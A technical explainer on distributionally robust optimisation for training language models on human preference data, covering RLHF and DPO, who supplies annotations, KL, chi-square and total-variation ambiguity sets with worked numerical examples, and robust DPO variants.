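# Choosing ambiguity sets when the true distribution of human preferences is unknown

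## The problem of training on one population's preferences and serving another

Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude tune their language models on human judgments. People compare two answers to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. A small group of people does the judging, and the much larger group who use the assistant may want different things. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a mathematical method for handling this mismatch. The developer chooses a set of populations the model might serve, called the *ambiguity set*, and looks for the model that performs best in the worst case across that set, instead of the one that performs best for the population that supplied the data. The outcome depends heavily on which populations are in the set, and the training data alone cannot determine which ones belong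 there.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The older recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They draw pairs of answers to each prompt $x$ from this model and ask people which answer is better. To these judgments they fit a reward model, a network that gives every answer $y$ a score $r(x,y)$. The usual link between scores and judgments is the Bradley–Terry formula:

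$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance. Developers choose the scores that make the recorded judgments most probable, which means minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model, or *policy* $\pi$, to maximise

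$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the fine-tuned model at the start of training. It measures the distance between them with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL also appears in DRO, where it measures how far one population's preferences are from another's. The penalty here applies only to the distance between policies, so it does not protect against a change of users.

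Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

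$Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their scores. So it cancels. What remains is a loss in the policy alone. Let $u_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the amount, on a logarithmic scale, by which the policy makes an answer more probable than the reference model does. The loss is then

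$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[u_\theta(x,y_w)-u_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) reports that DPO has become a standard alternative to RLHF for models with public weights. Much of the recent innovation is in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), but Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still lists preference data among the model's training material.

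The population enters these formulas through the expectation $\mathbb{E}$, which averages over the comparisons in the dataset without regard to who made them. Suppose 70 of every 100 annotators always choose a tactful answer over a blunt one, and the other 30 always choose the blunt one. The fitted score gap is $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$, the same as if all 100 annotators each chose the tactful answer 70% of the time. Optimisation then magnifies the split. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that gives either answer with equal probability, the optimal policy favours the tactful answer by $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1, for every user. If 70% of users prefer blunt answers, the model will almost always give them the answer they like less. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) takes this kind of reversal as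 its motivating case.

### Who supplied the judgments

The best-documented annotator pool, and one of the oldest, is the group of about 40 contractors OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that, of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Over 96% of the data was in English. OpenAI had picked the contractors partly because their rankings agreed with those of its own researchers, which presumably filtered out some of the people who would have disagreed. To save money, it had only one contractor label most comparisons, so disagreements over a particular pair usually went unrecorded. The prompts also came from a narrow group, mainly customers using a test interface whose waitlist had begun with OpenAI employees. The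 paper calls the contractors "clearly not representative" of the people the models would serve and affect.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether later annotator pools are broader. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documentation of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) and found that almost all the detail about annotators dates from 2022 and 2023, such as the fact that Anthropic's early annotators all lived in the United States. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still describes many preference judgments as coming from a very small pool of people, sometimes within the developer's own organisation. The Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), has 3,603 annotators, a large improvement on 40 contractors, but they all come from five countries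 (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India) and one labelling platform.

Developers increasingly use models to judge answers. Chalkidis reports that most of the training data for some model families is now model-generated. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version of this approach, a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles. This removes much of the human labour, but the problem remains because somebody chose the principles, and it is less clear than before whose preferences the data represent.

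Preference data also go out of date. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) followed people's moral preferences over repeated sessions and trained models on their earlier answers. For participants whose preferences had shifted, the models got worse over time in three of four settings. Evidence from language models similar to deployed ones is less direct. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) finds that models best match the most recent wave of opinion surveys. The paper links this to feedback from annotators of the day, but also notes that recent opinion is easier to find online, so ordinary pretraining text could explain some of the match.

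### What can change between training and use

A preference record has four parts: the user's group $g$, the prompt $x$, the pair of responses $v$, and the judgment $s$ of which response is better. Following Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, one can write the probability of a record as a product:

$$P(g,x,v,s) = P(g)\;P(x\mid g)\;P(v\mid g,x)\;P(s\mid g,x,v).$$

This is the chain rule of probability, which holds without any assumptions. We make an assumption only when we say that a factor will stay the same. Launching in a new country changes $P(g)$, the shares of the groups. If the same people start asking medical questions instead of homework questions, $P(x\mid g)$ changes. If they judge the same two answers to the same question differently than they did two years ago, perhaps because they have grown tired of flattery, $P(s\mid g,x,v)$ changes.

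Jian and Yang's training method sets separate limits on how much the groups, prompts and judgments can change, but it holds the distribution of response pairs, $P(v\mid g,x)$, fixed because a finished dataset contains fixed pairs. That distribution still changes when the model is in use, because annotators compared answers from an early version of the model and users see answers from the tuned one.

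Most datasets do not record $g$ in a form that training uses, and this blurs the factors together. What the model can learn is the pooled judgment

$$P(s\mid x,v)=\sum_g P(g\mid x,v)\,P(s\mid g,x,v).$$

If one group of users grows as another shrinks, the majority preference between two options can flip even though no one has changed their mind. The pooled data alone can't distinguish a change in the mix of users from a change in their values. A developer who wants to guard against only one of these needs information beyond the comparisons.

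### The worst case over an ambiguity set

Let $\ell(\theta;z)$ be the loss of a policy with parameters $\theta$ on a record $z$, and $L_Q(\theta)$ its average when records follow the distribution $Q$. Ordinary training minimises $L_{P_0}(\theta)$, where $P_0$ is the *nominal distribution*, usually that of the training data. DRO solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ L_Q(\theta)$$

over an ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$. The order of the two operations matters: the developer commits to one policy, and only then does the worst distribution for that policy count against it.

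The idea is much older than language models. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf's problem of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf sought the order that maximises expected profit under the least favourable distribution with that mean and variance. Rahimian and Mehrotra place DRO between two extremes. The problem is ordinary stochastic optimisation when $\mathcal{U}$ contains a single distribution, and classical robust optimisation when $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution over the possible cases, because then only the worst single case matters.

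Many sets between these extremes have the form

$$\mathcal{U}=\{Q : D(Q,P_0)\le\rho\},$$

and a developer has to choose each symbol. $P_0$ is the centre. Preference work normally puts the observed data there, as *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, even where the worry is precisely that selection bias or the passage of time has made those data a poor guide. $D$ measures how different two distributions are, and so gives the set its shape: it determines which changes count as small. Xu and colleagues, for example, build one version of robust DPO with KL as $D$ and another with the Wasserstein distance. The radius $\rho$ fixes how large a change the set admits. Other sets do without a single distance and state limits on averages, or on the shares of named groups, but they too need a starting point, a list of permitted changes and a stopping point.

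The highest loss over the set, $B_{\mathcal U}(\theta)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal U}L_Q(\theta)$, is the *worst-case bound*. If the deployment distribution lies in $\mathcal{U}$, then the deployment loss cannot exceed $B_{\mathcal U}(\theta)$. This follows directly from the definition of a maximum, so the only difficulty is establishing that the deployment distribution lies in $\mathcal{U}$. The bound also applies only to the loss used to compute it. DPO's loss measures how well a policy predicts recorded judgments, which is related to how well it serves people but not the same.

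### Four types of user

In a small example with invented numbers, users differ in how direct they want answers to be, on a scale from 0 to 3. A fixed assistant, trained mostly on people who want little directness, serves some users better than others.

| Type | Directness wanted | Share in training data | Assistant's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70% | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 25% | 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 5% | 0.9 |
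| D | 3 | 0% | 1.0 |

The nominal loss is $0.7\times0.1+0.25\times0.4+0.05\times0.9+0\times1.0=0.215$. A real developer with these data would not know the last figure in the table, because no type D user gave a judgment.

If the ambiguity set contains only the training population, the worst-case bound is 0.215. If it contains every possible population, the bound is 1.0, the loss if all users were type D. A crude set in between lets each type's share move by at most 10 percentage points. In the worst population in that set, A and B each lose 10 points and C and D each gain 10, which leaves shares of 60%, 15%, 15% and 10% and gives a bound of 0.355.

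Suppose the developer could instead ship a second assistant, a compromise that costs every type 0.4. Over the set of all populations it wins easily, 0.4 against 1.0. If the real users then resemble the training population, they bear a loss of 0.4 where the first assistant would have given them 0.215. The difference, 0.185, is *overcaution*: performance lost in the population actually met because the policy guards against shifts that do not occur. In symbols it is

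$$L_Q(\theta_{\mathcal U})-L_Q(\theta_0)$$

when that number is positive, with $Q$ the deployment distribution, $\theta_{\mathcal U}$ the robust policy and $\theta_0$ the policy from ordinary training. The cost is a familiar one in practice: *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) names increased conservatism as a frequent limitation of existing robust methods. A negative number means that the caution paid. With deployment shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the first assistant's loss rises to 0.44 and the compromise is better by 0.04.

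A developer who had used the 10-point set would have kept the first assistant, since 0.355 is lower than 0.4, and deployed it to those same users with a guarantee that the loss could not exceed 0.355. The actual loss is 0.44, which is 0.085 higher. This is *false safety*, a deployment loss above the worst-case bound because the real shift lies outside the set. Its size is $L_Q(\theta_{\mathcal U})-B_{\mathcal U}(\theta_{\mathcal U})$ when that difference is positive. Measuring false safety, like measuring overcaution, requires fresh judgments from the people who use the system. A shift outside the set can also be harmless. If every user were type A, that type's share would have risen 30 points, three times the permitted change, and the assistant's loss would fall to 0.1.

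## Sets that reweight the observed cases: KL and other f-divergences

The 10-point set in the example above limited how many percentage points each type's share could move. A more common approach limits the ratio by which each case becomes more or less frequent. Statisticians call measures built from these ratios *f-divergences*, and KL is the best known. They are convenient because the worst case usually has a formula, and computing it requires only the loss on each record, not information about who the users are. These same properties cause their main weaknesses.

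### Measuring change by ratios

Suppose the nominal distribution gives case $i$ probability $p_i$ and another distribution gives it $q_i$. A case may be a type of user, as in the example, or a single preference record. An f-divergence applies a function $f$ to each ratio $q_i/p_i$ and averages the results under the nominal distribution:

$$D_f(Q,P_0)=\sum_i p_i\, f\!\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right).$$

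The function must be convex and equal zero at 1, so a case whose probability stays the same adds nothing. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey the usual choices, which include these:

| Divergence | $f(t)$ | Resulting formula |
|---|---|---|
| KL | $t\log t-t+1$ | $\sum_i q_i\log(q_i/p_i)$ |
| Chi-square | $(t-1)^2$ | $\sum_i (q_i-p_i)^2/p_i$ |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert t-1\rvert$ | $\tfrac12\sum_i\lvert q_i-p_i\rvert$ |

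The f-divergences differ in how heavily they penalize changes in a rare group's share. Raising type C's share from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the chi-square divergence, while raising type A's from 70% to 75% adds less than 0.004. Each change adds 0.025 to the total variation distance.

### The KL worst case is an exponential tilt

For a KL set of radius $\rho$, the worst-case bound is the answer to this problem, where $\ell_i$ is the policy's loss on case $i$:

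$$\max_q \sum_i q_i\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}\le\rho,\qquad \sum_i q_i=1.$$

Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, solve it for general distributions. With finitely many cases the argument is short. First, replace the limit on divergence with a price $\tau>0$ per unit of it:

$$J_\tau(q)=\sum_i q_i\ell_i-\tau\Big(\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}-\rho\Big).$$

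For any $q$ in the set, the bracket is zero or negative, so $J_\tau(q)$ is at least the expected loss. The maximum of $J_\tau$ over all distributions is therefore an upper limit on the worst-case bound for any $\tau \ge 0$.

To find that maximum, set the derivative with respect to each $q_i$ to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to one. This gives $\ell_i-\tau(\log(q_i/p_i)+1)-\lambda=0$, so $\log(q_i/p_i)$ equals $\ell_i/\tau$ plus a constant, and

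$$q_i=\frac{p_i\,e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_j p_j\,e^{\ell_j/\tau}.$$

This is an *exponential tilt* of the nominal distribution. It multiplies each case's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the case's loss. A large $\tau$ gives a mild tilt, and a $\tau$ near zero puts almost all the weight on the worst case.

Substituting the tilt back into $J_\tau$ cancels the expected loss and leaves $\tau\log Z+\tau\rho$. Since this is an upper limit for every price, the best one is the lowest:

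$$B_{\mathcal U}=\min_{\tau>0}\Big\{\tau\log\sum_i p_i\,e^{\ell_i/\tau}+\tau\rho\Big\}.$$

At the minimising value of the multiplier, the tilted distribution has a KL divergence of exactly $\rho$, so the bracket is zero and the distribution attains the limit. We can therefore find the worst case by searching over the multiplier, a single number, instead of over all distributions.

In the four-type example with $\tau=0.5$, the factors for types A, B and C are $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$, $e^{0.8}\approx2.23$ and $e^{1.8}\approx6.05$. Multiplying the training shares by these factors and rescaling gives new shares of about 50%, 32% and 18%. The KL divergence of this reweighted population from the training population is 0.138 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the assistant's expected loss rises from 0.215 to 0.339. A developer who started from a radius of 0.138 would get $\tau=0.5$ from the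 minimisation.

Hu and Hong show that once the radius reaches $\log(1/\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the nominal probability of the worst observed case, all the weight sits on that case and the bound stops growing. Here $\kappa=0.05$, so at a radius of $\log 20\approx3.0$ every user is of type C and the bound reaches its maximum of 0.9.

Hu and Hong prove that the KL bound is finite only when very large losses are exponentially rare under the nominal distribution. Otherwise, the bound is infinite at every radius above zero. A bound computed from a finite dataset is always finite, because the dataset has a largest loss, but it could keep growing as more data came in.

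### Chi-square adds a multiple of the standard deviation

For the chi-square set, write $w_i=q_i/p_i$ for the factor by which case $i$ changes, and let $\bar\ell$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the loss under the nominal distribution. The factors average to 1, so the increase in expected loss is

$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i-\bar\ell=\sum_i p_i(w_i-1)(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(w_i-1)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)^2}\;\le\;\sqrt\rho\,\sigma.$$

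The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. Both become equalities when $w_i=1+\sqrt\rho\,(\ell_i-\bar\ell)/\sigma$, which is a legitimate choice as long as no factor is negative. The worst-case bound is then exactly

$$B_{\mathcal U}=\bar\ell+\sqrt\rho\,\sigma.$$

In the example $\sigma\approx0.203$. A radius of 0.4 makes the result comparable with the KL one, because the tilted population of 50%, 32% and 18% has a chi-square divergence of almost exactly 0.4 from the training population. The bound is $0.215+0.632\times0.203\approx0.343$, and the worst-case shares are 45%, 39% and 16%. The factors now grow linearly with the loss instead of exponentially, so the moderately dissatisfied type B gains more weight than under KL, and type C gains less.

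The formula holds up to a radius of about 3.1, where type A's share reaches zero. Beyond that it overstates the bound. At a radius of 19 it gives 1.10, which is more than any type's loss, while the true bound is 0.9. Training on the formula at such a radius would also give type A's loss a negative weight, so the developer could improve the objective by making answers worse for the people the assistant serves best.

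At small radii the choice between KL and chi-square hardly matters. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that for any smooth $f$ with positive curvature at 1, in the normalised form used above, the bound is approximately

$$B_{\mathcal U}\approx\bar\ell+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{f''(1)}}.$$

The curvature $f''(1)$ is 1 for KL and 2 for chi-square, so a KL radius of $\rho$ has about the same effect as a chi-square radius of $2\rho$. Their effects differ more as the radius grows, especially when a few cases have very high losses. For the KL set of radius 0.138, the approximation gives 0.322, below the exact 0.339, because the exponential factor magnifies type C's large loss.

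### Total variation and the worst fraction

A total variation radius of $r$ lets a fraction $r$ of the probability move anywhere. The most damaging shift moves it from the cases with the lowest losses to the case with the highest. If $r=0.2$ and only observed types can gain weight, 20 percentage points move from type A to type C. The shares become 50%, 25% and 25%, and the bound is 0.375.

The general formula, which Kuhn and colleagues trace to several earlier papers, combines the worst case with an average over a worst fraction:

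$$B_{\mathcal U}=r\,\ell_{\max}+(1-r)\times(\text{average loss over the worst }1-r\text{ of cases}).$$

Here the worst 80% of the training population consists of all of types C and B, plus 50 percentage points from type A, and its average loss is 0.244. The bound is $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.244\approx0.375$, as before.

That average over a worst fraction $\alpha$ is known in finance as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). It is also the worst-case average loss over the set of reweightings that make no case more than $1/\alpha$ times as common. This set suits preference data with hidden minorities because the CVaR limits the average loss of any group that supplies at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the records, even if nobody recorded who belongs to it. No record can be more than $1/\alpha$ times as common within such a group as in the whole dataset, so the group's average loss cannot exceed the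 CVaR. In the example, the worst 20% has an average loss of 0.525, so no group that makes up at least a fifth of the training population has a higher average loss.

A total variation set can also include types of people who are absent from the data. If type D is allowed, the worst case moves the 20 percentage points to D, and the bound rises to 0.395. Kuhn and colleagues connect this version to a model from robust statistics in which a fraction $r$ of a sample comes from an arbitrary source. A developer who expects at most a fifth of users to be unlike anyone in the data, and the rest to resemble the training population, can use $r=0.2$. The set is somewhat larger than that assumption requires, because its worst case replaces only satisfied users with type D. Replacing a random fifth of the training population with type D gives a loss of 0.372.

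| Set | Radius | A | B | C | D | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.138 | 50% | 32% | 18% | 0% | 0.339 |
| Chi-square | 0.4 | 45% | 39% | 16% | 0% | 0.343 |
| Total variation, observed types only | 0.2 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0.375 |
| Total variation, any type | 0.2 | 50% | 25% | 5% | 20% | 0.395 |

These bounds are close, but the choice of set can still change which policy to ship. Suppose a second assistant has losses of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6 for types A, B and C. Its losses have a larger standard deviation than the first assistant's (0.229 against 0.203) but a smaller range (0.5 against 0.8). With the radii in the table, its bound is 0.377 under KL and 0.395 under chi-square, so the first assistant wins under both. Under total variation with observed types only, the second assistant wins with a bound of 0.350.

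The main argument of Gotoh and colleagues is that choosing an ambiguity set, at least a small one, means choosing which kind of spread in the losses to penalise. A policy that reduces one kind can increase another, and they warn that a robust solution can be more fragile than the ordinary one when judged by a different set. They also show that for CVaR, when the set allows only a slight increase in any case's weight, the rise in the bound depends on the gap between the average loss and the *lowest* loss, because the reweighting first drops the best-served cases. A developer who wants to protect the worst-served users therefore needs a much smaller $\alpha$.

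### People absent from the data

When $p_i=0$, the ratio $q_i/p_i$ is undefined, and the standard convention is to add $q_i$ times the slope that $f$ approaches at very large ratios. That slope is ½ for total variation and infinite for KL and chi-square. Under KL or chi-square, a population with even one user in a million from an unrecorded group is therefore infinitely far from the nominal distribution, so no set with a finite radius includes it.

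In an earlier review, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) call it "popping" when a case with zero nominal probability gains weight in the worst case, and "suppressing" when an observed case loses all its weight. Total variation allows both, but KL allows only suppressing. The deployment population from the earlier example, with 10% of users of type D, has a total variation distance of 0.3 from the training population and an infinite KL divergence. If every user were of type D, the assistant's loss would be 1.0, which is higher than the worst-case loss of 0.9 under even the largest KL set.

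Reversing the arguments of KL allows distributions that put weight on unseen cases. Kuhn and colleagues call the resulting set, defined by $\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)\le\rho$, the likelihood set. Its distributions must still put some weight on every observed case. In the example, the worst-case distribution starts to put weight on type D at a radius of about 0.21. Computing this worst case requires knowing type D's loss, but no one of type D supplied a judgment. Assuming the worst possible loss doesn't help much, because DPO's loss has no fixed upper limit and the bound could become too large to be useful. This difficulty may be one reason why most work on total variation, as Kuhn and colleagues report, restricts the set to observed cases, which again excludes types like D.

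How serious the problem is depends on the nominal distribution. For their KL version of DPO, Xu and colleagues define the set around the joint distribution that generates prompts, pairs of responses and judgments. Many prompts missing from the dataset have positive probability under that distribution, so the distributions in a KL set around it can include them. But to make the method computable, they replace it with the empirical distribution, which gives probability $1/n$ to each of the $n$ recorded comparisons and zero to everything else. Almost every prompt a deployed assistant receives is new in its exact wording, so strictly speaking the deployment distribution lies outside every KL set around the empirical distribution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) make the related criticism in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* that KL sets typically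 fail to serve as confidence sets for the unknown distribution.

Some of this gap is sampling error, which a larger sample from the same source would shrink. But a group that the recruitment process never reaches will be missing from a sample of any size.

Changes in values raise a similar problem when most comparisons have a single judgment, as with InstructGPT. If the only judgment of a pair favours the tactful answer, no reweighting can produce a population that favours the blunt answer in that pair. It can only give more weight to *other* comparisons in which someone chose the blunt answer, and the model has to generalise from those. Reweighting is much better suited to a change in the mix of users. If every group is already in the data and each group's prompts and judgments stay the same, some set of weights on the records reproduces the new population, up to sampling error.

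### Similarity plays no part

The calculations above don't use the example's directness scale. If type B had wanted a directness of 3 and type D a directness of 1, every bound would be the same. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that worst-case losses over KL and other divergence-based sets are *law invariant*, meaning that they depend only on how often each size of loss occurs under the nominal distribution, so relabelling the cases doesn't change them.

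These sets can treat a tiny change as enormous. If all users reworded their prompts slightly, no deployment record would exactly match a training record. The KL divergence between the training and deployment records would be infinite, and the total variation distance would be 1, its maximum, just as if the users had switched to another language. The sets can also treat an implausible change as small. Two near-identical prompts may have different losses because of a quirk of the policy. The worst-case distribution will then put more weight on the one with the higher loss, although it is hard to think of a population that would ask only one of them. Optimizing for that worst case can make the policy overcautious about populations that do not exist.

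When the loss records only whether a model predicts a judgment correctly, law invariance also means that, for a given set, the worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary error rate. A model with a 10% error rate has a worst-case rate of about 29% over a KL set of radius 0.138, whether its errors are scattered at random or all fall on one group. A lower ordinary rate always gives a lower worst-case rate, except where the worst case has reached 100%. Minimising the worst-case rate therefore has the same solution as minimising the ordinary rate, a result that Hu and Hong prove for KL sets and probability objectives in general. Robustness of this kind changes the choice of policy only when the loss can take more than two values, as DPO's can.

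The reweighting depends only on the size of the loss, which can be high because a group was neglected or because an annotator was careless. Some methods deliberately give more weight to the records the policy already fits, instead of to those with high loss.

### KL and chi-square in one training pipeline

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* tests KL and chi-square sets side by side in language-model training. It reweights parts of the model's own responses, not users or their judgments, so it gives evidence about how the two divergences behave in optimisation but no direct evidence about changes in who the users are.

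Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO) trains a model with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and takes a separate reward for each token from a model trained with DPO. Its robust version, DRTO, divides each response into spans, cutting where the model had given less than 5% probability to the token it produced. These low-probability tokens often mark a transition between reasoning steps. Each span has at least 16 tokens, and each response has at most eight spans. Each of the 256 responses in a batch has equal nominal probability, split evenly among its spans. The KL version finds the best $\tau$ for the batch and applies the exponential tilt. The chi-square version minimises the mean plus $\sqrt\rho$ times the standard deviation.

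The researchers trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 mathematics problems and Qwen3-8B on 5,000 coding prompts. They tested the Llama model on five mathematics and science benchmarks and the Qwen model on three coding benchmarks. Several of the benchmarks differed from the training data in format, language or difficulty. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | RTO | KL version | Chi-square version |
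|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 73.2 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K, step-by-step prompt | 74.4 | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| GSM8K in Spanish | 66.0 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 18.0 | 18.8 | 22.4 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 26.3 | 26.3 | 27.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 87.8 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| MBPP (coding) | 60.6 | 70.2 | 69.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 37.8 | 40.5 | 40.0 |

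The chi-square version beats RTO on all eight benchmarks, and the KL version beats it on six. Training took 16% to 17% longer. Both versions also showed little sign of overcaution. When all three methods were trained on GSM8K's training problems and tested on its test problems, RTO scored 80.2%, the KL version 80.1% and the chi-square version 79.8%.

The gains over RTO are harder to attribute to robustness than they appear from the table. Each result comes from a single training run. In the mathematics runs, both robust versions also used a larger batch of generated responses than RTO (512 against 256) and half of RTO's initial penalty for moving away from the reference model. The biggest improvement, on MBPP, owes a good deal to a weak baseline, since plain supervised fine-tuning scored 69.4% there. With the same reweighting added to ordinary PPO, without the token-level rewards, GSM8K scores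 rose from 73.2% to 77.0% with KL and 77.4% with chi-square, but MATH-500 scores fell from 17.0% to 15.8% and 14.2%, respectively.

The comparison between KL and chi-square is weaker still, because the radii were 0.01 for KL and 0.1 for chi-square. By the small-radius formula, the KL version added about 0.14 standard deviations to the mean loss and the chi-square version about 0.32. At these radii the two objectives have nearly the same form, so the experiment mostly compares two strengths of the same penalty. A KL radius of 0.05 would have matched the strengths. The largest gap between the two versions was 18 of the 500 problems in MATH-500. That gap disappeared when the researchers treated whole responses, rather than spans, as the cases to reweight, and both versions scored 18.6%.

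## Bad labels or different people: two opposite uses of the same set

DRO gives extra weight to badly fitted comparisons, which can teach a policy to serve a neglected group better but can also teach it to repeat annotators' mistakes. Robust statistics, which dates from around 1960, has the opposite goal of limiting how much bad records can influence an estimate. Both approaches are used in preference training, sometimes under the same name.

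### Huber's contamination model

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber modelled bad data as a mixture. The observed distribution is

$$P_0=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon R,$$

where $P$ is the distribution the statistician wants to learn about, $R$ is an arbitrary source of bad records, and $\varepsilon$ is their share. An ordinary average offers no protection, because a single extreme record can move it anywhere. Huber's remedy was to penalise small deviations by their square but large ones only in proportion to their size, which caps the pull of any one record.

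Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, explain the difference from DRO by the order of events. In robust statistics the corruption happens before the statistician makes a decision, so the statistician can try to undo it. In DRO the data are sound, but the population may change after the decision. This suggests two different problems:

$$\text{Robust statistics: }\ \min_\theta\min_{Q\in\mathcal U}L_Q(\theta)\qquad\qquad\text{DRO: }\ \min_\theta\max_{Q\in\mathcal U}L_Q(\theta)$$

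DRO and the optimistic version can use the same set $\mathcal U$, such as every distribution that could remain after removing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training data. In the four-type example with $\varepsilon=0.2$, DRO removes the best-served fifth of users, which gives the average loss of 0.244 found earlier. The optimistic version removes the worst-served fifth (all of type C and most of type B), which gives an average loss of 0.138. Kuhn and colleagues note in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that many standard estimators from robust statistics are optimistic in this sense. However, a minimum over the set gives no worst-case bound.

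Huber's formula can describe a future population as well as past corruption of the data. In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) study the set of populations in which a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the nominal distribution is replaced by any other distribution. The worst-case bound is $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the average loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the largest possible loss. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, this gives the 0.372 from the earlier example. A paper that mentions "Huber contamination" may therefore be about bad training data or unfamiliar future users.

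### One divergence, two directions

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, present Dr. DPO as a distributionally robust form of DPO. Like KLDPO, the KL method of Xu and colleagues, it reweights comparisons within a KL set. But Wu and colleagues start from the log-likelihood of each recorded judgment, which is minus the loss, and choose the distribution that makes its average as *high* as possible. That is the best case in the set, not the worst. The two weightings are

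$$\text{KLDPO: }\ w_i\propto e^{\ell_i/\tau}\qquad\qquad\text{Dr. DPO: }\ w_i\propto e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}$$

where $\tau$ and $\beta'$ control how strongly each method reweights. Suppose the policy gives the recorded judgments in three comparisons probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability, so with $\tau=\beta'=1$ the KLDPO weights are proportional to one divided by the probability, and the Dr. DPO weights to the probability itself.

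| Probability of the recorded judgment | Loss | DPO weight | KLDPO weight | Dr. DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 33% | 15% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 33% | 24% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 33% | 61% | 13% |

The average loss is 0.84 with equal weights, 1.18 with KLDPO's weights and 0.56 with Dr. DPO's weights. Both reweighted datasets lie in the same KL set, which has radius 0.17.

DPO's gradient already gives more weight to comparisons the policy fits badly, because it multiplies each one by the probability the policy gives to the opposite judgment. With this factor included, the third comparison has 53% of the total gradient weight under DPO, 76% under KLDPO and 28% under Dr. DPO. The difference can be far larger in practice. Xu and colleagues use $\tau$ between 0.005 and 0.1 for their larger models, and at 0.005 a gap of 0.05 between two losses makes one weight about 22,000 times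 the other.

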